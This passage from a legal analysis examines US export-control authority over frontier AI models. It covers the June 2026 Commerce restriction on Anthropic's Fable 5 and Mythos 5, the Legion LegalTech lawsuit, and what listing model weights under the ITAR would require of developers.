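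The third candidate is access to the running model, which is what mattered to Anthropic's customers. It has the weakest support in the regulations.

### Interim controls and the missing process

Even if a model is technology, section 4817 concerns only emerging or foundational technology. The four House members asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public-notice process that they read the section as requiring before the government identifies a technology as emerging. They also asked on what basis Commerce claimed authority to skip that process if it had not completed it.

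Kessler later told the House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export license applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter.

That explains how BIS normally issues such letters, but not how Fable and Mythos became "emerging technologies" three days after their release. The word "interim" somewhat supports the government's position, since a temporary control would be of little use if it always had to wait for a long consultation. But if Commerce can both identify the technology and control it in one unpublished letter, the process the members described serves little purpose. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Commerce had never before used this provision against a commercially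 available AI model.

### Military-intelligence users and a worldwide bar

Section 744.22 avoids the problem of identifying an emerging technology, but it covers only military-intelligence users and uses connected with a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A license requirement for Chinese military intelligence would fit it easily, but Lutnick's requirement also covered civilians in countries outside that set, such as Portugal.

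The government's best argument is based on diversion, the transfer of an item from an approved user to a forbidden one. Section 744.22 lets BIS act when it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. An intelligence service that wanted to use Fable would be unlikely to sign up under its own name, and could open an account through a front company in any country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing a risk, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

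The diversion argument also doesn't fit well with Commerce's decision to restrict access by nationality. A front company can be incorporated in Delaware as easily as in Lisbon, and an American accomplice can share a password. If the danger was that any account might end up in the wrong hands, a bar based on nationality left out a large share of the accounts. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the company knew and could have vetted individually. In addition, section 744.22(b) refers to "specific" exports, a term that does not readily describe all exports to everyone.

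These objections do not make the whole order unlawful. A court might have upheld it for users in the listed countries, or for foreign employees who worked with the weights, and struck down the rest.

### Whether answering a prompt exports the model

According to HEAL Security's account, the letter covered activities including sending the model out of the country and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. If a paralegal in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarize a contract, the weights stay on a server in the United States, and Anthropic sends only the summary to Canada.

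If the paralegal is a Canadian working in Chicago on a visa, the government has to rely on the deemed-export rule. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, tests this theory against the text of the EAR. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, a word BIS interpreted narrowly in a 2016 rule. A release has to reveal the underlying technology, so seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access. Fable's users do not see its weights, architecture, or source code.

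The essay anticipates a reply based on *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this with its models. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, the government could argue that giving access to the model amounts to slowly releasing it.

Harvard Law Review answers by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, slowly and with difficulty. By the same reasoning, a chat session should not count as a deemed export just because the model could be distilled. The comparison is a good one, but distillation may be easier than reconstructing source code, and a foreign laboratory can automate it. That might be a reason for Congress or BIS to write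 a rule about large-scale querying, but it is a poor reason to read one into the word "release", and it does not apply to a paralegal using a model to work on one contract.

BIS's advisory opinions on remote use of cloud software, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, supported the same conclusion. Mayer Brown notes that companies had relied widely on these opinions and that all three were still on the BIS website at the end of June. An agency can change how it interprets its own regulations, but Commerce used a private letter to one company to reverse a position it had held for 17 years.

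In January 2026 the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote on June 30. The firm sees it as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power, and Rozenshtein reads it similarly. A bill that only one chamber has passed is limited evidence of what a 2018 statute means, since legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a power that an agency already claims. Together with the advisory opinions, though, the bill shows that both BIS and the House had assumed the existing rules did not cover remote access.

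Harvard Law Review finds no other legal route that clearly works. The Treasury Department administers economic sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But IEEPA bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. A 2019 executive order on foreign threats to American information technology deals mainly with imports.

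The essay is less convincing when it suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the EAR's exclusion for published software. Anthropic had offered Fable to the public as a service, but nobody outside the company could download it. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the essay's main argument, because if using Fable reveals nothing of the underlying technology, public use could hardly have published it.

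### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and did not challenge it in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington, DC. Legion, a San Jose company, uses Anthropic's models to build drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It asked the court to set the order aside and to block its enforcement during the case. The company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not win back ground lost to competitors during a suspension.

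According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Legion also claimed that Fable and its answers were informational materials. The case, *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, could have produced the first court ruling on whether a prompt and a reply amount to an export.

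Lutnick withdrew the license requirement a week after the filing, and Legion dropped the suit once access returned. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers said that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". The case ended without a decision on any of the legal questions. A future plaintiff could raise them again, but a court has little time to decide them when a restriction lasts less than three weeks.

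### A nationality bar without a munitions listing

A company that handles defense articles expects to need permission before a foreign employee can see the technical data. For two weeks in June, Anthropic faced a similar requirement for its own staff under Commerce law, although neither export-control list had an entry for its models. The government did not have to define a frontier model, set a threshold, name any comparable product or say publicly what the company had done wrong.

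Anthropic objected to that procedure more than to the power itself. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. In its June 12 statement, the company called for a statutory process based on technical facts and said the order did not meet that standard.

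Kessler expects more government rules on the release of frontier models. For now, he pointed to a June 2 executive order that directs federal agencies to create a voluntary framework for developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. That framework looks less voluntary after the June letters. According to S&P Global, when Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that the industry had now seen that BIS can restrict a model's spread if its developer does not follow the order's pathway. Another developer had already limited the first release of its new models, on June 26, to a small group of partners at the government's request.

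Mayer Brown suggests a more regular process within the Commerce system, in which BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items it has not yet placed elsewhere on its control list. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a license, but BIS could not lift the control with a letter to one company. The same would be true of a listing on the US Munitions List, because the State Department would have to amend its regulations both to add the listing and to remove it.

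## What would make model weights a defense article

The State Department could put model weights on the US Munitions List without a new law. Section 38(a)(1) of the Arms Export Control Act (AECA) authorizes the President to decide which items are defense articles, and those items make up the list. The President must use this power to further world peace and US security and foreign policy, but the provision does not limit it to weapons, physical goods or products made for armed forces.

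The President has delegated the power to designate defense articles to the Secretary of State, who needs the Defense Department's concurrence, according to Lexaris' *Purpose and Definitions*, a copy of the opening part of the ITAR. The regulations don't require Commerce's concurrence, although DDTC consults it on individual cases. State and Defense could therefore move model weights to the Munitions List without the agreement of Commerce, which has regulated AI models so far.

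### The test for a new listing

eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* sets out State's criteria. State *may* designate an article that meets the terms of an existing entry or has performance capabilities equivalent to those of a listed article. It *shall* control an article that provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage such that it warrants control". State judges whether the advantage is critical and warrants control, so it has discretion even where the policy says "shall".

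The regulations do not define "critical advantage." According to eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*, when DDTC applies this test to a single product, it considers the product's function and performance, as well as other countries' controls on such products. Those include controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about 40 countries. If China adopted its draft control on weights, State could cite that too, although China does not belong to Wassenaar.

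The intended use of an article after export does not by itself determine whether it belongs on the Munitions List. A developer could not keep its weights off the list just by promising to sell only to civilians, and an army's use of a chatbot to draft letters does not make the chatbot a defense article.

An earlier version of the policy, preserved on the legal site Chan Robles as *Policy on designating and determining defense articles and services*, was much narrower, covering only articles specifically designed, adapted or modified for a military application. A general-purpose model would have failed that test however useful it was to an army. Under the current test, the State Department can list a civilian product because of what it can do.

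### Adding an entry by rule

The Department of State's "targeted revisions" of 2025 are the best recent guide to how it might write an entry for weights. The final version of August 27, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), added large underwater drones to the Munitions List. The entry covers uncrewed, untethered vessels that weigh more than 3,000 pounds and can operate without human interaction for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles.

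Commenters objected that oceanographers and oil and gas companies use such vessels. State agreed that some have civil uses but kept the entry because a buyer could easily turn one into a weapon, a weapons carrier or a surveillance platform. It gave military reasons for the entry's main numbers. It estimated that 3,000 pounds is the smallest size that would allow significant weaponization, and that the information used to direct such a vessel stays useful for about 24 hours. A vessel moving at roughly three knots covers 70 nautical miles in that time.

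A frontier model raises the same problem, since it is a commercial product that a buyer could put to military use. But State would have trouble finding a number that works as well as a vessel's weight. BIS defended its threshold of 10^26 training operations only as a proxy for performance. A test of what the model can do, such as how often it breaks into a defended network, would fit State's criteria better. With such a test, though, a developer could not be sure whether a model was a munition until after training and testing it.

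State also created an exemption for underwater drones of up to 8,000 pounds. Their owners can send them abroad temporarily for certain civil uses without a license, as long as no foreign person gains ownership, control or registration of the drone. A similar exemption for weights might let the San Francisco developer run its model on its own server in Dublin but not give the file to a customer in Seoul.

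A large civilian market would not necessarily keep weights off the Munitions List. In assessing costs and benefits, the Department of State considered an item's "effect or utility" rather than its market prevalence or economic value, and it did not estimate what the new entries would cost. However, it did count growing commercial use in favor of removing some anti-jam antennas. It explained in its interim rule of January 2025 that these antennas also no longer gave a critical military advantage and that other countries producing them did not control them as munitions. By the same reasoning, a developer's best argument against listing would be that foreign companies already offer equally capable models, especially ones anyone can download.

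The January rule also added a narrower entry for exoskeletons. It covers only those still in development with Defense Department funding, and it excludes any that the contract identifies as being for both civil and military use. An entry for AI models written the same way would not cover commercial models.

State does not have to seek public comment before changing the list, because it treats changes as a military or foreign affairs function, which is exempt from the usual notice-and-comment procedure. It chose to take comments on the January rule and left eight months before the changes took effect. But in August it made some further changes that it had not proposed, such as adding the F-47 fighter to a list of aircraft whose specially designed parts it controls.

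### Category XXI and acts of Congress

State can sometimes control an article without first writing an entry for it. Category XXI, the last on the list, temporarily covers articles that no other category describes. According to the text on eCFR, an article can stay there until State amends the appropriate category, and the rules set no deadline for the amendment. The director of DDTC's policy office decides whether to put an article in Category XXI, whether to control its unnamed parts as well, and which license exemptions to withhold.

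A Category XXI decision is the State Department's nearest equivalent to the letter Commerce sent Anthropic in June. It would let State act against one model quickly, without first defining a frontier model. But it is less clear how far the director could go alone. The ITAR require Defense's concurrence for designations and allow only amendments to change the list's scope. They also describe the factors for a Category XXI decision as part of a procedure that begins with a company's request. The category's text does not require such a request, so State could argue that it may act without one.

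Congress could also add model weights to the Munitions List by statute, as it did with commercial satellites in 1999. It could write its own definition without having to find that weights provide a critical advantage, and bar the State Department from removing them later.

### Existing entries that might cover a model

A developer also has to check whether its model is already on the Munitions List. Under the ITAR's order of review, the developer starts with the model's general characteristics, finds the category they suggest, and compares the model with each entry in that category. No entry mentions AI models or weights, but several describe functions that a model could perform.

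| Entry | What it covers | Names software? | Uses "specially designed"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XI(a)(5)(i) | Command and control systems that network or employ certain other defense articles | No | Yes |
| XI(a)(7) | Developmental electronic equipment or systems funded by the Defense Department | No | No |
| XI(b) | Electronic intelligence systems that exploit or analyze the electromagnetic spectrum | Yes | Yes |
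| XI(c)(19) | Parts, equipment or systems that are classified or in development using classified information | Only classified software | No |
| XII(a)(1) | Fire control systems | No | No |
| XII(c)(6)(iii) | Multispectral imaging systems that automatically classify or identify military targets | No | No |
| XIII(b)(3) | Military or intelligence cryptanalytic (code-breaking) systems and software | Yes | No |

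A Munitions List entry can cover model weights even if it does not name software. The eCFR's *Technical data* includes software "directly related to defense articles" and information required to operate those articles. Weights that help run a listed weapon could therefore come under the ITAR whether they count as software or as information. The distinction between software and information matters more under the EAR's deemed-export rule. The weights of a general-purpose model usually do not directly relate to any defense article.

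### The "specially designed" test

Some entries cover only items that are "specially designed" for a purpose. eCFR's *Specially designed* defines this phrase in two steps. Software meets the first step if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance or function in the entry, or if it is for use in or with a defense article. The second step excludes some of the items that meet the first.

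The release most useful to an AI company covers software developed for general purposes, with no knowledge that it would be used in a particular product or type of product. Another covers software developed with the knowledge that it would be used with both defense articles and goods not on the list. A developer with military customers might have to rely on the second release, because "knowledge" includes awareness that a use is highly probable, and a company cannot avoid having it by ignoring the facts.

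The company has to prove either claim with documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts. Without them, it loses the release even if its account is true. An AI developer would therefore need to record a model's intended use while building it. The releases also do not apply to entries that lack the phrase "specially designed", such as the one for cryptanalytic software.

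### Asking DDTC for a ruling

A company can file a commodity jurisdiction request without first registering with DDTC. DDTC consults the Defense and Commerce Departments and considers the product's form, fit, function and performance, along with the history of its design and use. For software, "form" means its design, logic flow and algorithms, and "fit" means its ability to connect with a defense article.

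DDTC is supposed to send a preliminary response within 10 working days. If it has not ruled after 45 days, the company can ask it to hurry. A company that disagrees with the ruling can appeal within the same department, first to the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Defense Trade Controls, who has 30 days to answer, and then to the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs.

A ruling that a model falls under the EAR would be valuable because it would take the model out of the "specially designed" entries and the clause on defense-funded electronics. But State can override the ruling with a later one or a change to the list. Asking for a ruling is also risky for a company, because DDTC could find that no entry describes the model but that its military advantage is critical enough for Category XXI.

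### A general chatbot model

Suppose the San Francisco developer trains a model on public text and sells access to it for writing, coding and research. The weights are almost certainly not a defense article today, because no entry on the Munitions List describes the model and nothing ties its weights to a particular weapon.

The best argument that model weights are a defense article comes from the ITAR's definition of the term, which includes "models, mockups or other items that reveal technical data" about items on the Munitions List. In the Law Reform Institute's tests, public chatbots produced information that was probably technical data, so a lawyer could argue that their weights are items that reveal it. But "models" appears next to "mockups", so it most naturally means physical models of equipment. Technical data also excludes information in the public domain, and much of what a chatbot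 learned may have come from public sources. A broad reading of the definition would make nearly every capable model a munition, and no agency is known to have read it that way.

State could still write a new entry that covered the model. The case for doing so would depend on how much the model helps a military or intelligence service and whether that service could get the same help elsewhere. A finding of critical advantage would be hard to defend on the merits for an ordinary chatbot with many foreign competitors, though the developer might be unable to challenge it in court.

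### A general model with strong offensive cyber ability

A model like Claude Mythos 5 is a closer case. The entry for cryptanalytic software seems relevant, though finding a bug in a program is different from breaking a code, and the entry is limited to "military or intelligence" software. A developer would argue that a general-purpose model is neither, but the developer could not use the general-purpose release as proof.

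The entry for electronic intelligence applies "regardless of transmission medium", so it might cover traffic on computer networks, but only if the software is specially designed for intelligence purposes. Another entry in Category XI covers electronic-warfare systems that hinder the "operation, or effectiveness of adversary electronics". Those words could describe a cyberattack, but the examples that follow concern jamming and other electronic countermeasures.

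The June letter is indirect evidence that such a model is not on the list. With narrow exceptions, an item on the munitions list is not subject to the EAR, so Commerce could restrict Mythos 5 only if it was not a defense article. The letter does not bind State, which did not rule on the question. The weights are probably not a defense article today, but this is less certain than for an ordinary chatbot.

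This is also the general-purpose model that State could most easily add to the list. The ITAR measure software's performance capability by how effectively it performs a designated function. If the model could break encryption as well as a code-breaking program already on the list, State could designate it for equivalent performance, regardless of why the developer built it. If it was only good at finding bugs, State would probably have to show a critical advantage, which would depend partly on how the model compared with the tools intelligence agencies already have. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could reproduce one exploit would be of little use in making that comparison.

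### A model fine-tuned for targeting

If a developer fine-tuned its chatbot model on drone footage to find tanks and send their coordinates to an artillery unit's fire control system, the new weights would very probably fall under the ITAR. Fire control systems are on the Munitions List whether or not they were specially designed for military use, and software directly related to them is technical data.

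Whether model weights are a defense article becomes less certain as the model's link to a weapon weakens. If the model only summarizes intelligence reports and ranks possible targets for an officer, the closest entry may be the one for command and control systems. That entry applies only to systems specially designed to network or employ certain defense articles. Records showing that the developer also built the same version for disaster-relief agencies might take the model out of that entry.

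The original chatbot model would keep its civilian status. The ITAR treat the modification of an existing design as development, so the fine-tuned version has its own development history. The developer could end up with two files of the same size, containing nearly the same numbers, and need a license to export only one of them. It would have to keep them apart, because a defense article remains under the ITAR after a company builds it into a civilian product. Merging the targeting weights into the commercial model could therefore bring that model under the ITAR too.

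### A version built under a defense contract

A version of a model that the Defense Department funds to plan supply shipments may have no function that resembles a weapon. The clause on developmental electronics could still cover it, because that clause depends on who funds the work. The clause applies to contracts dated July 1, 2015 or later, but excludes equipment already in production and equipment that the contract identifies as being developed for both civil and military applications. A sentence in the contract identifying both applications may therefore exempt the model from this clause, but not from any other entry that describes it.

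Without that sentence, the outcome is uncertain. The clause refers to "equipment or systems" and does not mention software, while the entry for electronic intelligence does. This suggests that a file of weights delivered alone falls outside the clause. But the ITAR define a system as a combination of parts, software and other elements that work together. If the developer delivers servers with the model installed, the product could be a system, and the weights could be technical data directly related to it.

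It is also unclear when a model leaves development. The ITAR define production in factory terms, such as serial production and assembly lines, but a developer can copy finished weights at almost no cost. A company in this position would benefit from settling the wording before it signs the contract, or from asking DDTC for a ruling.

The case for treating model weights as a defense article would be much clearer if the model were trained on classified material. Category XI covers any part, equipment or system "being developed using classified information", and classified information relating to a defense article is itself technical data. If the Defense Department only buys access to a finished commercial model, it is probably not funding development, so the clause on department-funded development should not apply.

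### Getting off the list

Section 38(f) of the AECA requires the President to review the list periodically, determine which items no longer need control, and report the results to Congress. It does not require the President to remove those items. Before removing an item, the President must notify the House and Senate foreign affairs committees and wait 30 days. The notice must describe any controls that other laws will impose on the item. Section 38(f) does not require notice or a waiting period for adding an item.

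The provision does not give the committees a vote, and the wait is short, though longer than the 18 days the June restriction lasted. State could relieve a developer sooner by granting licenses, but the weights would stay on the list. The notice would also raise the question of what should replace the munitions control. With ECCN 4E091 gone, BIS would have to write a new entry or let the weights fall under EAR99.

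Section 38(h), as published on OpenJurist, bars courts from reviewing the designation of items as defense articles "in regulations issued under this section". If State added frontier weights by rule, a developer could not ask a judge to decide that they give no critical military advantage. Congress amended section 38 in 2025 but did not change either provision, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile.

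### What a court could still review

Section 38(h) protects the decision to put a kind of item on the list, but not clearly every later claim that a particular product fits the description. If an entry covered models above some level of cyber ability, a developer could accept the entry and argue that its own model fell below that level. The developer could make this argument in a criminal case, where the government would have to prove that the company willfully violated the rules.

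A Category XXI decision may be more open to challenge in court than a new entry. If the director made the decision by letter, a developer could argue that State had not made the designation "in regulations" and that section 38(h)'s bar on judicial review did not apply. State would still dispute that a court could review the decision. Its position in the ITAR is that its decisions under the AECA are a highly discretionary foreign affairs function and that the Administrative Procedure Act does not allow review of them.

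That position is open to question. The foreign affairs exemption that State cited for its 2025 revisions, section 553(a)(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act, concerns how agencies make rules. Whether a court can review those rules is a separate issue that an agency cannot settle by regulation. But judges tend to be cautious about national security decisions, so a developer could not count on winning even if a court heard the case. A constitutional challenge would not depend on the Act, and the exporters of encryption software who sued in the 1990s relied on the First Amendment.

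## What munitions rules would require of an AI developer

Suppose the State Department adds an entry to the US Munitions List that covers the San Francisco developer's next model. The model is unclassified, and the developer has no military customers. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) would apply to the company while it was still training the model, well before it sent anything abroad.

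### Registration

*22 CFR Part 122* requires a US company in the business of manufacturing defense articles to register with the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), even if it makes only one and never exports it. The developer might argue that training a model is not manufacturing, or claim one of the ITAR exemptions for companies that produce only unclassified technical data or make articles solely for experimental or scientific purposes. But an exempt company cannot get an export license until it registers, and the developer would need licenses for many of its own researchers, so in practice it would have to register.

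The government uses registration to track who is in the munitions business, and registering does not give a company the right to export. A senior officer who is a US person signs the registration statement, and the company renews its registration every year. The company must disclose any foreign ownership or control in the statement. DDTC presumes foreign control if foreign persons own 25 percent or more of the voting shares, unless one US person controls at least as many. The company must report a change of directors, senior officers or owners within five days and give 60 days' notice before selling control to a foreign person. A developer that raises money from foreign investors would have to check these rules at each funding round.

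The registration fee is small. A new registrant pays $3,000 a year, and a company that received more than five approvals in the past year pays $4,000 plus $1,100 for each approval beyond the fifth. Record-keeping could be a greater burden. Registrants must keep records of how they make, acquire and dispose of defense articles and technical data, generally for five years, and must let DDTC or customs officers inspect those records at any time. Engineers copy a model's weights between many machines during training, and the ITAR do not specify whether each copy would need its own record.

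### Training the model

A munitions entry for weights would also restrict related technical data, which under the ITAR include the information required to design, develop, produce or operate a defense article. The developer's unpublished training code, choice of architecture and recipe for mixing training data could all qualify, whereas ECCN 4E091 named only the weights. The ITAR exclude general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, so a researcher could explain to anyone how neural networks learn, but might need a license to explain the developer's own method for keeping a very large training run stable.

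A company can release technical data in conversation, on a screen or by handing over a password. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *22 CFR Part 120*, it needs authorization before it gives a foreign person a password or key that could open the unencrypted data, even if that person never uses it. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* (2026) applies the same reasoning to everyday engineering and lists a debugging session, a video call about system design and access to a code repository as possible exports. This is one small firm's reading, but it follows the regulation's text closely.

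It is harder to say when a partly trained model becomes a defense article. Developers save partial copies, called checkpoints, throughout a training run. The ITAR treat unfinished products such as castings as defense articles once their shape, material or function clearly identifies them as such. DDTC could apply this idea to a checkpoint that already met the terms of the entry. If the entry depended on what the model could do, a foreign engineer might have free access to the project one day and need a license the next, after a test showed that the latest checkpoint had a listed capability.

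State usually treats software as technical data, but it names some software directly on the Munitions List and could do the same with weights. It did so again in August 2026 for intelligence-analysis software, in a rule that extended a "temporary" 2015 change until August 2028. Naming weights as software would help the developer little, even though the ITAR's deemed-export rule refers only to technical data. A foreign employee who learns technical data by inspecting a defense article has still received a release, and helping that employee develop or use the model would be a defense service, which also needs approval.

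### Foreign staff

The developer would apply for permission rather than the foreign employee, because the ITAR generally do not allow a foreign person to hold an export license. It could request a license or a technical assistance agreement, which is a contract DDTC approves in advance that lets the company share technical data or provide defense services. The signer must be a US person inside the company with independent authority to investigate the transaction and refuse to sign.

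Under 4E091, a permanent foreign employee of a US company would not have needed a license in most cases. The ITAR have no equivalent for the foreign staff of an ordinary American company. Their exemption for employees of mixed nationality, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, applies to foreign organizations that DDTC has already approved to receive a defense article. It generally covers employees who hold only the nationalities of NATO or EU members and a few other allies. If DDTC approved a laboratory in London to receive the weights, an Italian employee there could generally work with them without a separate approval, while an Italian on a work visa in San Francisco would need a license.

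The developer should expect DDTC to refuse applications for some employees. State has a "policy of denial" for countries under a US arms embargo, which means it normally rejects applications to send them defense articles. In the January 2025 text of the Code of Federal Regulations, the countries under the general policy were Belarus, Burma, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. Others, including Russia, which the State Department (2021) added in March of that year, come under a policy of denial with stated exceptions. Because the ITAR count a release to an employee as an export to every country where that person has ever been a citizen, the policy also affects people who gave up a listed nationality long ago. The ordinary ITAR exemptions do not apply to these countries unless the embargo provision makes an exception.

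State changes the list fairly often. It removed Cambodia in November 2025, according to Crowell & Moring, and Syria on October 1, 2026. Naharnet's *US removes Syria from arms export ban* (2026) reports that requests involving Syria now get case-by-case review, so a Syrian researcher's chances of approval would have improved overnight for reasons unrelated to AI. The changes also affect the Commerce system, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes its own list of arms-embargoed countries from State's. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* provides that State's list controls if the two differ.

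### A laboratory of 1,000 researchers

In an example with invented figures, the developer employs 1,000 researchers, all of whom work with the weights or with unpublished details of how it trains them. Of these, 400 are foreign persons, and 150 of those 400 hold or have held the nationality of an embargoed country.

| Group | Researchers | Position once the entry takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| US persons | 600 | Keep working without a license |
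| Foreign persons who have never held an embargoed country's nationality | 250 | Stop until DDTC approves them |
| Foreign persons who hold or have held an embargoed country's nationality | 150 | Stop, and DDTC would probably refuse |

40 percent of the researchers would lose access on the first day, and 15 percent would probably not get it back unless they became US persons. The 600 US persons include green-card holders. The ITAR disregard a US person's past and present foreign nationality, so a Chinese citizen with a green card and an American born in Iran could both keep access.

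If DDTC approved the other 250 one at a time, the developer's registration fee for the following year would be $4,000 plus 245 times $1,100, or $273,500. That is a small sum for a large AI company. The delay would do more harm, because researchers could not work on the project while they waited. DDTC can also suspend or revoke an approval without prior notice.

The EAR would be less strict for some of the 150, because it counts only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* notes. Suppose 40 of the 150 have since become citizens of Canada or another country that is not under embargo. Commerce would treat those 40 as nationals of their new countries and apply its rules for embargoed countries only to the other 110. To apply the State test, the developer would also have to ask its foreign staff for a full history of their citizenships,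 which many employers do not hold.

It is unclear how closely the invented laboratory resembles a real one. Just Security describes foreign nationals as a "substantial portion" of the US AI workforce in key technical fields but gives no number. Statistics on where researchers were born or took their first degrees would not be enough, because many people who came from abroad now have green cards or US citizenship. The comparison depends on what share of researchers are still on temporary visas, and what share of those hold or have held a Chinese, Iranian or Russian passport. A leading developer could work out both figures from its own personnel files.

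Foreign researchers without a license could move to unlisted models or to work that uses only published information, and the developer would have to keep them away from the controlled project. Universities, national laboratories and defense contractors do this with a *technology control plan*, a written set of rules on who may see what. According to Just Security, a good plan for an AI laboratory would include detailed logs of how staff use internal models, screening of personnel, digital and physical security, training and regular audits. Just Security thinks such plans can greatly reduce the risk without shutting out foreign talent. That is plausible if the worry is that an internal model might occasionally reveal controlled information. If the model itself is on the Munitions List, foreign staff would still need a license to work on it, even with a plan in place.

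State could soften the transition by letting existing staff keep working while DDTC processed their applications. The ITAR allow it to suspend or modify any of their provisions temporarily in the interest of US security and foreign policy, and one such temporary change, for intelligence software, has been in effect for eleven years. State has also been willing to correct an entry it found too broad. In September 2026 it issued a rule narrowing its controls on some underwater drones, about a year after it had added large ones to the list.

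In June 2026, Commerce barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two models for 18 days, with a few hours' warning at most. The munitions requirements would take effect less suddenly, but they would have no end date.

### Storing and running the model abroad

The developer could keep a backup of the weights in Dublin without a license if it encrypted them properly. The State Department (2019) created this exception so that companies could send and store technical data using foreign networks. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* requires that the data be unclassified. The encryption must be at least about as strong as AES-128, a common standard, and the data must stay encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient. No third party may have the means to decrypt the data, which rules out a cloud company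 that holds its customers' keys. The developer may not deliberately send the data to a country on State's embargo list or store it there. BIS has a matching exception in the EAR.

This exception also helps developers within the United States. Access to the encrypted file alone is not a release, so a foreign system administrator in San Francisco could maintain the backups without a license, as long as nobody gave them the key.

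The exception would not allow the developer to run the model in Dublin. A processor needs the unencrypted weights to compute an answer, so the server must decrypt them first. Under the ITAR, using a key to put technical data into unencrypted form outside the United States is a release, and that release is an export. This is true even if an American enters the key from San Francisco and no one in Ireland sees the weights. Some AI chips keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the processor, but that decryption would still happen in Ireland.

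Without a license or another exemption, the developer would therefore have to serve its foreign customers from data centers in the United States. Even the backup might need a license if State listed the weights as software, because the encryption exception, like the deemed-export rule, refers only to technical data. State could avoid this by adding weights to the exception when it wrote the entry.

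### Customers abroad

If the customer in Seoul wanted its own copy of the weights, the developer would need a license to send them, and the controls would still apply to the copy after export. Passing it to another Korean company would be a *retransfer* under the ITAR and would need DDTC's approval, even though the weights never left Korea. State could use Blue Lantern, its program for monitoring exported defense articles, to check how the customer was using the weights. State may also revoke a license without notice whenever it considers this advisable, so the customer could lose its permission about as abruptly as Fable 5's users lost theirs.

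Most customers only want access through an API. With these customers, the developer's difficulty would be the rule on defense services, which covers help with the "operation" or "use" of a defense article. An engineer who showed a Korean bank how to adapt the listed model to its loan records would very probably be providing a defense service, as would an instructor who taught the bank's staff to run it. The developer would need an approved agreement before either began.

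It is less clear whether plain API access is a defense service. The developer could argue that it operates the model itself and the bank receives only the results, just as a farmer who orders a satellite photograph does not operate the satellite. But the bank chooses every prompt, and in ordinary English it is using the model. There is no known DDTC ruling on this point. The developer could ask for an advisory opinion, though DDTC's opinions do not commit it to approving anything. If API access did count, every foreign customer would need an approved agreement, which would be workable for a few large companies but impossible for a public chatbot with millions of users.

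American customers would also have trouble, because they too employ foreigners. After the June 2026 order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every route by which a foreign employee could reach the restricted models, including sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that call a model without showing the user which one. A munitions listing that covered API access would make this emergency task permanent.

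### Exemptions for close allies

Since September 2024, the United States has let approved parties in Australia and the United Kingdom trade many defense articles with American companies without a license. *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each party to a transfer to be a US person registered with DDTC, a national government department of one of the three countries, or an "Authorized User" that DDTC has accepted. The transfer must be to or within the three countries. DLA Piper (2026) reports that more than 700 Australian and British organizations and people had become Authorized Users by the time State issued its final rule in December 2025.

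The UK's AI Security Institute, which lost access to Anthropic's models in June, is part of a national government department, so this exemption might let the developer give it the weights themselves without a license. A British company could also receive them if it became an Authorized User.

State keeps a list of technologies that the exemption does not cover. It did not shorten that list in its final rule, and it could add model weights to the list on the day it put them on the Munitions List. The exemption also excludes transfers valuable enough that the law requires notice to Congress, and it is not obvious how to value one copy of a model that cost billions of dollars to build. The exemption would probably not help a British engineer in San Francisco, because British nationality does not make someone an Authorized User.

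Canada has its own, older exemptions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 126* (2022). They cover many unclassified articles for use in Canada by government bodies or by people and companies registered with the Canadian government, again with a list of exclusions. For transfers that still need a license, the State Department has set up faster processing for all three countries.

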